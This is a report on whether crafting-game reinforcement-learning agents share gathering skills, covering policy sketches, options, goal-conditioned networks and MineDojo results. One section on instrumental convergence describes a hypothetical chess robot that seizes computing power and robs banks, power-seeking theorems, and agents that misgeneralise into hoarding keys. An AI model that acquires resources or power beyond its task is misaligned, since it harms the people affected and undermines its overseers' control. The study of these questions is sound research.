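# Shared gathering skills in goal-conditioned and hierarchical crafting agents

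## Crafting worlds, gathering skills and the question they raise

Crafting games are video games in which players turn raw materials into tools and use the tools to reach better materials. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, test agents in Minecraft, the best-known crafting game, and in several simpler imitations. These games are useful for studying how skills transfer between tasks because goals that look unrelated often begin the same way. For example, a player who wants a bed, a boat or a stone pickaxe first gathers wood from a tree.

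An agent that practises many such goals will collect a great deal of wood, but we can't tell from its success what it has learned. It may have one wood-gathering skill that serves every goal, or a separate routine for each. It may also have picked up a tendency to collect wood whether or not the goal requires it. That last possibility connects a fairly technical question about games to an older argument in AI safety that agents with very different aims will tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources.

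### Worlds and tech trees

Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2021) count 371 unique items in Minecraft in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, the plan for MineRL, a contest between Minecraft-playing programs. They connect the items in a graph, usually called a tech tree, with an arrow from one item to another wherever a player must have the first before getting the second. One player would need several hundred hours to cover the whole tree.

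A short stretch of it leads from a log to a stone pickaxe. The player strikes a tree by hand until it drops logs. One log makes four planks, four planks make a crafting table, and two planks make four sticks. At the table, three planks and two sticks make a wooden pickaxe. Bare hands get nothing useful from stone, but the wooden pickaxe breaks it into cobblestone. Three pieces of cobblestone and two more sticks make the stone pickaxe, which can mine iron. The whole chain uses nine planks, and three logs provide twelve, so "enough wood" for this goal means three logs, and a fourth adds nothing.

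MineRL's main task, ObtainDiamond, follows the same chain much further. An agent starts at a random spot with no items and has 18,000 frames, or fifteen minutes of play, to obtain a diamond. The diamond earns a high reward, and the prerequisite items earn smaller ones. Guss and colleagues consider it practically impossible to reach a diamond by naive random exploration. In *HierarchyCraft*, which presents a software package for building artificial tech trees, Fédérico, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit the learning algorithm DreamerV3 with the first diamonds collected without prior training or knowledge of the game. They report that this took roughly 100 million steps and 17 days on a graphics processor.

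Smaller worlds make it more practical to train and compare many agents. Hafner introduced Crafter, a flat grid world with Minecraft-like rules, in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). *AgentKit* (2024), which uses Crafter to test agents built on language models, describes a top-down view of seven by nine cells, 17 possible actions, and a tech tree of 22 achievements on seven levels. Making a stone pickaxe takes fewer steps than in Minecraft because Crafter has no planks or sticks. The agent collects wood, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe, mines stone and then makes the stone pickaxe. Drinking water and eating a cow are also achievements, and neither needs wood.

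Fédérico and colleagues point out that Crafter's tech tree has no entries for finding water, walking back to a table, or helpful extras such as using a sword against skeletons. A tech tree records only what the rules require. *Craftax* (2024) presents a much faster environment in the same family. Its mechanics are more complicated, and the reinforcement learning algorithms of that year could not solve it.

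*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) uses the simplest world of the group, and the one where gathering is easiest to see. Its agents learn in a two-dimensional grid of scattered raw materials, where a single USE action handles both gathering and crafting. USE on a material adds it to the agent's inventory, and USE at a toolshed, workbench or factory converts what the agent carries into something else. The paper lists the steps for each of ten crafting goals. A plank takes wood and a toolshed, and a stick takes wood and a workbench. The steps for a gem, the longest recipe, are to get wood, use a workbench, get iron, use a toolshed and use the finished axe. Wood appears in eight of the ten recipes, and the other two, cloth and rope, need only grass and a crafting station.

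Andreas and colleagues reward the agent only for completing the final goal, not for picking up wood along the way. In ObtainDiamond, by contrast, prerequisite items carry their own rewards, and in Crafter collecting wood counts as an achievement. An agent in those two worlds may therefore gather wood simply for the reward.

### Policies, goals and options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give the formal vocabulary that most later work on reusable skills shares. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a; one step later the environment returns a reward r, which is just a number, and a new state. A policy π is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network. Training looks for a policy with a high value, meaning a high expected sum of discounted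 future rewards:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Andreas and colleagues set it at 0.9, so a pointless detour to a tree that delays a reward by ten steps leaves it worth about 35 per cent of its undelayed value (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With γ at 0.999, the same detour would leave it worth about 99 per cent.

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), takes the current goal g as input along with the state s, so one network can behave differently in the same state when the goal changes. STEVE-1, a Minecraft agent that follows short written instructions, and the language-guided agents of the MineDojo project use policies of this kind. Suppose the agent stands near a tree with an empty inventory. The probability of walking to the tree should be high if g is "make a plank" or "make a stick", and low if g is "make rope".

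However, the notation does not guarantee that g has any effect. If every goal in training requires the same first move, a network can ignore the goal during that move without losing reward.

Another way to reuse behaviour is to divide it into options, which Sutton and colleagues define as triples ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The sub-policy π chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state the agent reaches. In their example of opening a door, I restricts the option to states with a door present, π reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and β ends the option when the door is open. For gathering wood, I might contain the states with a tree in view, π would approach the tree and strike it, and β would equal 1 once a log enters the inventory.

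Sutton and colleagues use the term "policy over options" for the rule that picks the next option when one ends. This policy can be learned like any other. This report uses the broader term "high-level controller" because in some systems a person or a fixed script picks the next option.

The triple does not include the final goal. A gathering option will fetch a log whether or not the agent has a use for it, so the controller has to determine when a log is worth fetching. A hierarchical agent can therefore gather too much either because the controller starts the option when the goal doesn't require wood, or because β fails to stop it in time. The second fault is easy to introduce by accident because, in the basic version of an option, β depends only on the current state. A rule such as "stop after three new logs" also depends on how many logs the agent held when the option began. Sutton and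 colleagues need an extended version, the semi-Markov option, for rules that depend on what has happened since the start.

### Why different goals might lead to the same means

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One of these is the drive to acquire resources. A later post on his site, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes a robot whose only goal is chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting more of both. In the post, this harmless-looking goal leads the robot to break into computers and rob banks.

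Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it the form that most later writers use. He argued that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The step from this claim about the world to a conclusion about agents depends on the agents' ability to see that these aims are useful. Bostrom expects that ability to grow with intelligence, other things being equal, so he writes mainly about hypothetical superintelligent systems.

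He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests a psychological tug that willpower occasionally resists. Nobody would normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so serves many of their goals. The complaint applies to crafting agents as well. An agent may go to the tree at the start of every task only because that helps it complete the task, without having a drive to do so.

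*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) summarises a mathematical version by Turner and colleagues, who define the "power" of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. They prove that, in a wide class of environments, optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move towards high-power states. The grid world of Andreas and colleagues provides a toy example. If its ten goals are treated as equally likely reward functions, a state in which the agent holds a log has a higher average value than an otherwise identical state without one, because the log saves time on eight goals and does no harm on the other two.

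In crafting worlds, the premise about usefulness holds because the designers wrote it into the rules. Whether training leads an agent to pursue what is useful remains uncertain. Bostrom's argument that agents will do so assumes an agent that works out what it needs, and a small network trained by trial and error may not do this.

An agent could also learn to value gathering without such reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that tends to precede reward. If gathering precedes reward on many tasks, training strengthens it on all of them, and the network may end up treating gathering as an end in itself. Ngo and colleagues make the nearest published argument. Their heuristic is that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. For example, many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources, which they write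 "could lead to the goal of acquiring resources being consistently reinforced". They compare this to humans evolving a desire for social approval, which correlated with reproductive success in the ancestral environment. They add that it is no coincidence that resources also feature in the instrumental convergence argument, because what helps on many training tasks will probably help after training too, for roughly the same reasons.

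Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will bring the goal about. A network can walk to any tree in view out of habit, without predicting anything. The habit version of their argument is therefore a weaker adaptation that is easier to test, and an agent that fits it would not confirm their claim about goals. They also present their claim as a hypothesis about systems much more capable than any crafting agent.

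Two of their qualifications matter for training and testing such agents. First, they classify the resource example as a spurious correlation between reward and features of the environment, and they accept that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many such correlations. Whether it removes this one depends on the tasks, because adding goals that need wood strengthens the link between wood and reward, while adding goals like rope weakens it. Second, the correlation need not be perfect. A policy might learn the general aim together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where that aim does not lead to reward.

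In the grid world, that would mean an agent that fetches wood by default but has learned not to when the goal is rope or cloth. On all ten training goals, it would behave exactly like an agent that gathers only what it needs. Telling them apart would require a new goal whose recipe has no wood, or an old goal with the wood already in the inventory.

### Shared, unprompted and habitual gathering

Three claims about gathering are easy to confuse. The names for them below are this report's working labels, and none of the works above separates the claims in quite this way.

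A shared skill is a single learned behaviour that serves several goals using the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For example, an agent has a shared skill if the same parameters gather wood for both planks and sticks. A change to the skill for one goal then affects the other, so disabling the parameters that gather wood for planks also stops the agent gathering wood for sticks. Researchers want this kind of sharing. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties they would like a lifelong learner to have, including reusable skills that it acquires before any task reward makes them useful. They know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in one agent.

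Unprompted gathering is collecting a resource because the final goal requires it, when the agent has been given only that goal. For example, an agent told to make a stone pickaxe, with no mention of wood, heads for a tree. An agent that always heads for trees would do the same, so it is better evidence if the agent goes to the tree when its inventory is empty but goes straight to building the table when it starts with three logs.

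Habitual gathering is collecting a resource that the current goal does not need, or that the agent already has in sufficient quantity. For example, an agent with the goal of making rope stops for wood on its way to the grass. The sign of habitual gathering is that the agent's rate of gathering stays high when the need disappears. Similar behavior has appeared outside crafting games. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents earned reward for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so every key was useful. At test time keys outnumbered boxes, and the agents still collected keys competently, though they could no longer use most of them.

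These properties can occur in most combinations. Andreas and colleagues compare their main method with an "independent" baseline that learns a separate policy for each task. If the baseline's policy for planks succeeds, it has learned to reach the wood without being told to, but it shares no parameters with the policy for sticks. The main method reuses one wood-gathering network across tasks, but the agent receives a list of steps that includes "get wood" by name. A habit could likewise be stored in one shared network or in ten separate ones.

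Using the same gathering skill for many goals does not show that an agent gathers out of habit. Suppose every training goal requires wood and every episode starts with an empty inventory. An agent that gathers only when the goal requires it and an agent that gathers regardless will both gather in every episode. They collect the same logs and earn the same reward, so training has no reason to favor either one, and an observer who sees only these episodes cannot tell them apart. Adding more goals would not help if they all required gathering wood first, because both agents would still act correctly every time.

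The evidence has to come from episodes in which the two agents would act differently. Choosing these episodes takes care, because collecting a spare log is often a sensible precaution. In ordinary Crafter, an agent's score depends on how often it unlocks each of the 22 achievements, all available in the same world, so it may use wood it does not need yet for a table or a sword a minute later. To call the extra wood a habit, an experimenter has to rule out such later uses, for instance by setting a single goal, ending the episode as soon as the agent reaches it, and training the agent the same way.

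## Sub-policies shared by labelling the steps of each task

The most direct way to give an agent one gathering skill is to tell it which steps of its tasks are the same. Andreas and colleagues do this with policy sketches, which are short lists of names for the steps of a task, such as "get wood, use toolshed" for a plank. The agent runs the same network for steps with the same name, so it uses one network for the first step towards a plank and the first step towards a stick, both named "get wood". The names don't specify what wood looks like or when a step is complete, and the agent gets no reward for completing a step.

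### From a list of names to a working skill

The method creates one sub-policy for each step name. Each sub-policy is a neural network with its own parameters and a single hidden layer of 128 units. It takes a description of the current state and outputs a probability for each ordinary action and for one extra action, STOP. To make a plank, the agent samples actions from the "get wood" network until it draws STOP, then switches to the "use toolshed" network. These sub-policies are options in the sense of Sutton and colleagues, except that they may start in any state and STOP replaces the termination condition β.

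As with basic options, the sub-policies do not take the goal as input, so in a given state "get wood" gives each action the same probability whether the agent is making a plank, making a stick or looking for a gem.

Training alternates between practice and correction. The agent attempts various tasks until it has a batch of 2,000 recorded steps. For each step i it keeps the state s, the action a, the name b of the sub-policy that chose the action, the task τ, and the return q, which is the discounted reward that followed. It then moves the parameters θ_b of each sub-policy in this direction:

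∇J(θ_b) = Σ_τ Σ_i ∇ log π_b(aᵢ | sᵢ) · (qᵢ − c_τ(sᵢ))

The inner sum covers the steps that sub-policy b chose during task τ. The gradient of the logarithm points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The bracket compares the return with c_τ(s), a prediction of the return from that state. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The outer sum adds up these corrections from every task whose sketch contains the name b, which is how the tasks share the sub-policy.

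The function c_τ that makes the predictions is called a critic, and each task has its own. Suppose the agent is near a tree with an empty inventory, and its average return from there is 0.5 when the task is making a plank and 0.02 when the task is getting a gem. A single critic that ignored the task might predict 0.26 for both. A sensible move towards the tree would then look like a success in the plank episode and a failure in the gem episode. These errors cancel out over many episodes, but they make learning noisier.

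The agent learns what each label means from the combination of tasks in which it appears, because nothing in this procedure defines "get wood" as getting wood. If making planks were the only task, the "get wood" network could fetch the wood and also go to the toolshed, leaving the other network with nothing to do. The stick task rules this out because it starts with the same network but ends at the workbench. The "get wood" network is useful in both tasks if it fetches wood and then passes control to the next network.

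### How much practice each skill gets

These are the ten crafting goals and their sketches:

| Goal | Sketch |
|---|---|
| Plank | get wood, use toolshed |
| Stick | get wood, use workbench |
| Cloth | get grass, use factory |
| Rope | get grass, use toolshed |
| Bridge | get iron, get wood, use factory |
| Bed | get wood, use toolshed, get grass, use workbench |
| Axe | get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed |
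| Shears | get wood, use workbench, get iron, use workbench |
| Gold | get iron, get wood, use factory, use bridge |
| Gem | get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed, use axe |

Eight of the ten sketches include "get wood", five include "get iron" and three include "get grass". If the agent practised all ten goals equally often, the wood network would be trained on 80 per cent of episodes, the iron network on 50 per cent and the grass network on 30 per cent. An agent with a separate policy for each goal would have to learn to fetch wood for sticks from the 10 per cent of episodes devoted to making sticks.

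The real proportions differ because the agent starts with the shortest sketches and gets longer ones only when its average reward reaches 0.8 on every task it already has. At first it practises planks, sticks, cloth and rope, so wood and grass each appear in two of the four tasks and iron in none. The agent first needs iron for the bridge. By then it has learned to get wood from the plank and stick tasks and to use the factory from the cloth task, so only one of the bridge's three steps is new. Without this head start the agent would have little chance of learning the longer tasks because, as Andreas and colleagues note, an agent acting at random essentially never finds the reward in tasks of four or five steps.

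The method also samples each available task in proportion to one minus its average reward, so the agent practises more often the tasks it does badly. A task with an average reward of 0.9 gets an eighth as many attempts as one with 0.2. This moves practice towards the harder goals, but discounting shrinks the return for the early steps of a long recipe. At the paper's discount rate, a move towards a tree has a return of about 0.015 when forty more steps remain to a gem, against 0.35 when ten more steps remain to a plank. Of the eight tasks that train the wood network, the short ones therefore probably shape it most.

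### Results on familiar and held-out goals

In the crafting world, Andreas and colleagues compared their method with an "independent" baseline, which shares nothing between goals, and with two main alternatives, a "joint" agent and the option-critic. The joint agent has one network for all goals and receives the complete sketch as input, so it has the same information as the main method but no separate network for each step. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) designed the option-critic, described in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, to learn options without labels. It learns the sub-policies, their stopping rules and the choice between them from the task reward alone, and the designer sets only the number of options.

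In a separate experiment, Andreas and colleagues trained the agents on eight of the ten goals and then tested them on the other two, the bed and the axe. The table gives the share of attempts in which each agent succeeded.

| Agent | All ten goals in training | Held-out goals, sketch provided | Held-out goals, no sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-policy per name | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.01 | not applicable |
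| Independent | 0.44 | not applicable | 0.01 |
| Option-critic | 0.47 | not applicable | 0.42 |

Four of the ten goals have two-step sketches, so an agent that mastered those and little else would score just over 0.4, and the alternatives all score close to that. The most informative comparison is with the joint agent, which had the sketches but did hardly better than the independent agent. The benefit therefore came from using the sketches to structure the policy, rather than from the information they contain.

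When each critic was a constant instead of a prediction based on task and state, the agent performed less than half as well as the full version after 3 million episodes. Critics that used only the task or only the state gave results in between. Starting with short sketches and favouring unsolved tasks each helped, and combining them worked best.

When the agent received a sketch for a held-out goal, it ran the named sub-policies in order with no further training and completed the task 77 per cent of the time. Making a bed is a good test of this transfer because the agent had learned to get grass only as the first step of a task, and here it had to do so after making a plank. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of transfer in simple grid worlds, where two source tasks together contain every subtask of a third.

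The axe is a much weaker test, because its sketch is identical to the first four steps of the gem's, and the gem stayed in the training set. An agent that can get a gem already makes an axe on the way. If both goals count equally in the average of 0.77, the success rate for the bed must be at least 0.54, even if the agent made the axe every time. So the agent did recombine sub-policies to some extent, but the average may overstate how well it does this.

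In the condition without sketches, the agent had to find a sequence of its existing sub-policies by trial and error, with a reward only for the finished item. Eight names give 4,096 possible sequences of four, a far smaller search than one over individual movements. The agent did almost as well as with the sketch. Andreas and colleagues write that the baselines earned at most negligible reward on the held-out goals, but they report 0.42 for the option-critic, more than half of what their method achieved.

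The option-critic baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) re-examined the option-critic in FourRooms, a small maze with no crafting, and found that in roughly three fifths of states a typical option had settled early on a wrong action and stopped learning. Adding more options did not improve any single one, but made it less likely that all of them would fail in the same place. With random exploration added inside the options during training, the average number of steps a single option needed to reach the goal fell from 307 to about 55. If the crafting baseline had the same fault, part of the gap between 0.47 and 0.89 comes from poor exploration rather than the lack of labels.

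### What sharing costs

A shared network is not given the goal, so it cannot adapt to what comes next. Suppose the agent stands at position 0 on a line, with trees at −3 and 5, a toolshed at −5 and a workbench at 7. A shared policy that always goes to the nearest tree walks 3 steps to −3. Making a plank then takes 2 more steps to the toolshed, for a total of 5, while making a stick takes 10 more steps to the workbench, for a total of 13. If the agent makes planks and sticks equally often, the average is 9 steps.

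An agent with a separate gathering policy for each goal would also need 5 steps for a plank. For a stick, it would take 7 steps, walking to the tree at 5 and then to the workbench at 7. Its average would be 6 steps, so sharing makes the average trip 50% longer. If the shared policy always used the far tree, planks would take 15 steps and its average would rise to 11.

The best shared choice depends on how common each goal is. If more than five eighths of the tasks were sticks, the far tree would give the lower average, and the agent would pass up a tree three steps away even when making a plank. This would look strange to someone who watched only the plank episodes, but it is a compromise with the other goal. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Crawshaw, 2020) calls such conflicts negative transfer, which occurs when tasks with different needs share a model and improving it for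 one makes it worse for another.

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) distinguishes two kinds of optimality, which helps to show where the loss arises. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest reward possible under the given division into subtasks. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it. In Dietterich's example, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. The upper door is two steps from the goal and the lower door is six. If the subtask is only to leave the room, the robot takes the nearer door, even when the other would make the whole trip shorter. That policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

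Dietterich deliberately chose the weaker standard because a subtask that ignores its context is easier to share and reuse. He also showed that the designer can fix the example by giving the robot a penalty of 2 for using the upper door and 6 for the lower one. The best way to leave the room is then also the best way to reach the goal.

The trees on the line correspond to the doors, but no single pair of penalties works for both goals. For planks, the penalty should be 2 for the tree at −3 and 10 for the tree at 5. For sticks, the penalties are swapped. Each tree's penalty averages 6 over the two goals, so only distance distinguishes them, and the shared policy goes to the nearer tree.

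The sub-policies of Andreas and colleagues learn from the reward for the whole task, so they are not shortsighted in quite the way that Dietterich's door-seeking robot is. If sticks were the only goal, "get wood" would learn to use the tree at 5, and the trip would take 7 steps. A subtask rewarded only for reaching wood would go to −3, and the trip would take 13. Their method takes extra steps only when goals with different needs share the network. An average of 9 steps is hierarchically optimal for a hierarchy with one gathering policy that does not receive the goal as input. Adding the goal as an input makes 6 possible. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which discusses Dietterich's framework, describes a general form of this remedy, in which the designer can pass the relevant features to the subtask as parameters.

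That remedy loses some of the benefit of sharing. If the designer replaced "get wood" with a separate name for each crafting station that can come next, the eight sketches would split into two for the toolshed, four for the workbench and two for the factory. Each version of the sub-policy would suit its purpose better but would learn from fewer tasks.

*Reward Machines* (2020) provides evidence that giving subtasks their own rewards can lead to worse policies on these goals. It presents several learning methods that track a task's progress through a diagram of its stages, and tests them on the ten crafting goals across ten random maps. One method learns an option for each step and rewards it for completing that step as fast as possible. This method learned quickly but often settled on suboptimal policies. Another method, which learns a single policy that takes the current stage as an input,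 usually ended up with better ones. The options in that test had the local rewards that Andreas and colleagues avoid, so the result does not show how their kind of sharing affects the final policies.

A sketch also fixes the order of the steps. The bridge sketch puts iron before wood, although either order works in the game. An agent that starts beside a tree will therefore go to the iron first and come back for the wood. The reward-machine tests removed such unnecessary orderings.

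An agent following a sketch also loses performance when the world is unpredictable, because it cannot switch sub-policies until the current one stops. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) calculates this loss in a small grid world with random movements. An agent that finishes each subtask before choosing another takes 12 steps on average. The average falls to 11 if the agent can choose again at every step, and to 8 if it has also been trained for choosing that way.

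Researchers who give agents instructions in formal logic have raised similar objections. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) list policy sketches among the methods that handle new tasks by dividing them into parts. They note that these methods may find poor solutions because nothing coordinates the parts. *LTL2Action* (2021) instead gives the policy the full instruction. Because the policy has access to all the remaining steps, it can choose a tree based on where the workbench is.

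### Learning when to use an old skill

A sketch fixes in advance when the agent will gather. Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to make that decision itself. The agent works in two Minecraft rooms with coloured blocks on the floor. It has four kinds of task, each in six colours: find a block, get it (pick it up), put it down, and stack two of the same colour. The agent doesn't craft anything, but the tasks build on one another as recipes do.

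The agent learns them in stages, and people decide which tasks each stage adds. At every stage the agent keeps its old policy and builds a new one around it. For the instruction "get blue", a switch first selects either the old policy or a direct action. If it selects the old policy, another component issues a two-word instruction such as "find blue", which the old policy carries out to the end. Otherwise the agent takes an ordinary action, such as picking up the block in front of it. A table of which choices tended to follow which in successful episodes also influences these decisions.

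Training at each stage begins with only the old tasks, so that the new policy learns how to call the old one. New tasks are added once the average reward passes 0.9. Updates then change only the new components, not the old policy. In policy sketches, by contrast, every new task that uses "get wood" also alters that skill. Shu and colleagues protect the old skill from negative transfer but give up the chance to improve it.

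In the rooms used for training, the hierarchical agent completed 97 per cent of "get" tasks and an ordinary single network completed 96.5 per cent, although the single network took longer to learn. The difference was larger when Shu and colleagues trained both agents to get a block that was alone in the room, then tested them with other blocks present. The hierarchical agent picked up the right block 94 per cent of the time and the single network 29 per cent. With only one block in the room during training, the single network could succeed without using the colour in its instruction. The hierarchical agent had to name the colour whenever it called its "find" skill, which already distinguished between colours.

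Shu and colleagues also removed the wall between the two rooms, and success on "get" tasks fell to 65 per cent for the hierarchical agent and 45 per cent for the single network. They attribute the difference mainly to the hierarchical agent calling "find" again if the first attempt fails. Part of its advantage therefore comes from repeating the old skill rather than having a better one.

In two of the paper's printed plans, the agent calls "find" according to need, which a fixed sketch cannot do. In one, the agent starts in front of the block it wants and picks it up without calling "find". In the other, the first call to "find" does not bring the agent to the block, so it calls "find" again. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the agent does this.

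### What the agent learns and what the labels impose

In the work on sketches, the agent learns for itself how to recognise and reach wood, and when to hand control to the next network. The success with the bed suggests that what it learned is a skill it can use in other contexts.

The designer decides which tasks share a sub-policy. Eight tasks use one wood-gathering network because the designer put the same two-word label in all eight lists of steps. The experiments establish that such a network can serve many goals and that it helps a great deal, but they cannot show whether an agent would have formed one on its own. Methods that look for skills without labels address that question.

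An agent given a sketch does not gather unprompted either, since "get wood" is part of its instructions. Without sketches, the agent came closer to gathering unprompted. It received only the reward for a bed or an axe, and it learned to call "get wood" because the item required it. But it chose from eight separate skills, one of which was already gathering wood, and it needed practice on the new goal to find the right sequence.

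Habitual gathering had little chance to appear. The sketches for cloth and rope never start the wood network, so an agent following them would fetch wood out of habit only if the grass network had learned to do so. No sketch contains "get wood" twice, so an agent that begins with an empty inventory never practises starting the wood network while already holding wood. In that situation, it might stop at once or fetch another log. An experimenter could test this by giving a trained agent a log at the start of the plank task and counting how many more it collects before it draws STOP.

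## Single networks that take the goal as an input

Labelling the steps of every task is laborious when there are thousands of tasks. A designer can instead train one goal-conditioned policy on all of them. All goals then use the same parameters, but the agent may still learn more than one way of getting wood, because a large network has room for a separate routine for each goal.

Sharing all parameters does not guarantee better learning. The joint agent of Andreas and colleagues also used a single network for all its goals, and it gained very little from sharing them.

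Goal-conditioned agents in Minecraft learn to gather materials from reward or by imitating recorded human play. Reward makes agents more likely to repeat gathering that led to success. Imitation makes them gather about as often as people did in similar situations, whatever those people wanted the materials for. Recent agents often combine the two methods.

### Making the network use the goal

A network can receive the goal as an input and still use it badly. *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with two Minecraft tasks, collecting logs and hunting sheep, which both begin with finding a target and walking up to it. The networks learned by copying successful runs. In one version of the experiment, the agent did both tasks on grassy plains with trees and animals around. In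 the other, it hunted sheep on a snowy plain, which has similar terrain but white ground. The network that had to do both tasks on grass performed significantly worse.

The snow helped because the terrain indicated the goal. A network could go to trees on grass and to sheep on snow without using its goal input. On the shared plain, it had to act differently in the same scene depending on the goal, and the search and approach steps common to both tasks did not make up for that difficulty.

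Cai and colleagues blame a common design, in which the network simply joins the features of the picture to the features of the goal. Their remedy, the Goal-Sensitive Backbone, brings the goal into several layers of the part that processes the image. Each of these layers computes

x′ = σ(g) ⊙ f(x) + x

Here x is the image's features, arranged in channels, and f(x) is the result of processing them further. The list g comes from the goal and has one number for each channel. The function σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its number. A channel that responds to bark could therefore be multiplied by nearly 1 when the goal is logs and by nearly 0 when the goal is sheep. The final term passes on the original features unchanged, so the network can share some features across all goals while strengthening or weakening others.

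The agent also estimates how many steps remain before it reaches the goal and uses this estimate to choose its actions, which raised its average success rate by 27 per cent. The complete method doubled the performance of the best earlier method on many of the study's 20 tasks.

### Gathering learned from reward

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted agents that could pursue a much wider range of goals, so in *MineDojo* they assembled more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks, each described in English. A program can check success on about half of them, which cover survival, combat, harvesting materials and climbing the tech tree. The rest are creative tasks, such as building a haunted house, and have no simple test. Each checkable task also specifies the agent's starting conditions, including its inventory, so the suite could pose the same crafting goal with and without wood.

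Nobody can write a step-by-step reward for thousands of tasks, and a reward for final success alone comes too rarely to learn from. Fan and colleagues therefore derived a reward from YouTube videos. They trained a model called MineCLIP on 640,000 short clips of Minecraft play, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. One part of the model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for 16 frames of video. Training makes the two embeddings similar when the sentence and clip belong together and dissimilar otherwise.

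While an agent plays, MineCLIP compares its last 16 frames with the goal sentence and with several decoys. For "shear a sheep", the decoys might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The model gives the goal sentence a probability P, and the agent's reward for that step is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

where N is the number of sentences in the comparison. With four sentences, guessing would give 0.25, so a probability of 0.6 earns 0.35 and a probability of 0.2 earns nothing.

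This reward measures how much the video looks like the goal, which does not always reflect progress. When the goal was a fixed object such as a portal, the agent could learn to stare at it without moving closer. Fan and colleagues corrected this by rewarding the increase in P from one step to the next. A tree is also a fixed object, so an agent trained with the original reward to collect wood might well have had the same problem.

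The policy receives MineCLIP's embeddings of the current image and the goal, along with the agent's position, heading, last action and immediate surroundings. It joins these inputs and passes them through further layers, much like the design that Cai and colleagues later found weak. Training covered 12 tasks in three groups of four, with one agent for each group. None of the tasks involved crafting, wood or stone. The closest were milking a cow and shearing a sheep, and the agent started with the bucket or shears it needed. It still had to use its goal in these tasks, because cows, sheep and pigs stood in the same place and only the right animal counted.

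The table gives percentage success rates for the four animal tasks. The last column gives the results for a single network that Fan and colleagues trained on all 12 tasks.

| Task | Reward for success only | Hand-written reward | MineCLIP reward | One agent for all 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 91.5 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3 | 48.3 | 83.5 | 46.8 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0 | 52.3 | 12.1 | 73.5 |
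| Hunt a sheep | 0.3 | 41.9 | 8.1 | 27.0 |

Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and hand-written rewards across the eight tasks that had both. With MineCLIP, though, the same network succeeded in 83.5 per cent of its cow hunts and 8.1 per cent of its sheep hunts. The two rates were close with hand-written rewards, so the gap may arise because MineCLIP's reward is less accurate for sheep, rather than because the network lacks a hunting routine that it can direct at any animal. The results are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points over three training runs in the success rate for milking a cow.

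The single agent for all 12 tasks did better than the three group agents on six tasks, worse on four and about the same on two. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that some tasks helped one another and others interfered. But the agents also differed in how they were trained. The single agent learned by imitating successful attempts from the earlier training, while the group agents learned mainly by trial and error. The single agent's improvement at shearing, from 12.1 to 73.5 per cent, may be due more to imitating successes than to sharing a network with other tasks.

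Their test on new tasks is more informative. The agent had never had to hunt a pig or collect string from a spider, and at first it succeeded in only 1.3 and 1.6 per cent of attempts, respectively. After brief further training, it reached 46.0 and 36.5 per cent. Fresh agents with the same image encoder, reward and amount of practice reached 0 and 12.5 per cent. Fan and colleagues attribute the initial failure to the agent's lack of experience with these targets. Its experience with pigs may even have been unhelpful, because pigs were distractors in the animal tasks and attacking one had never brought success.

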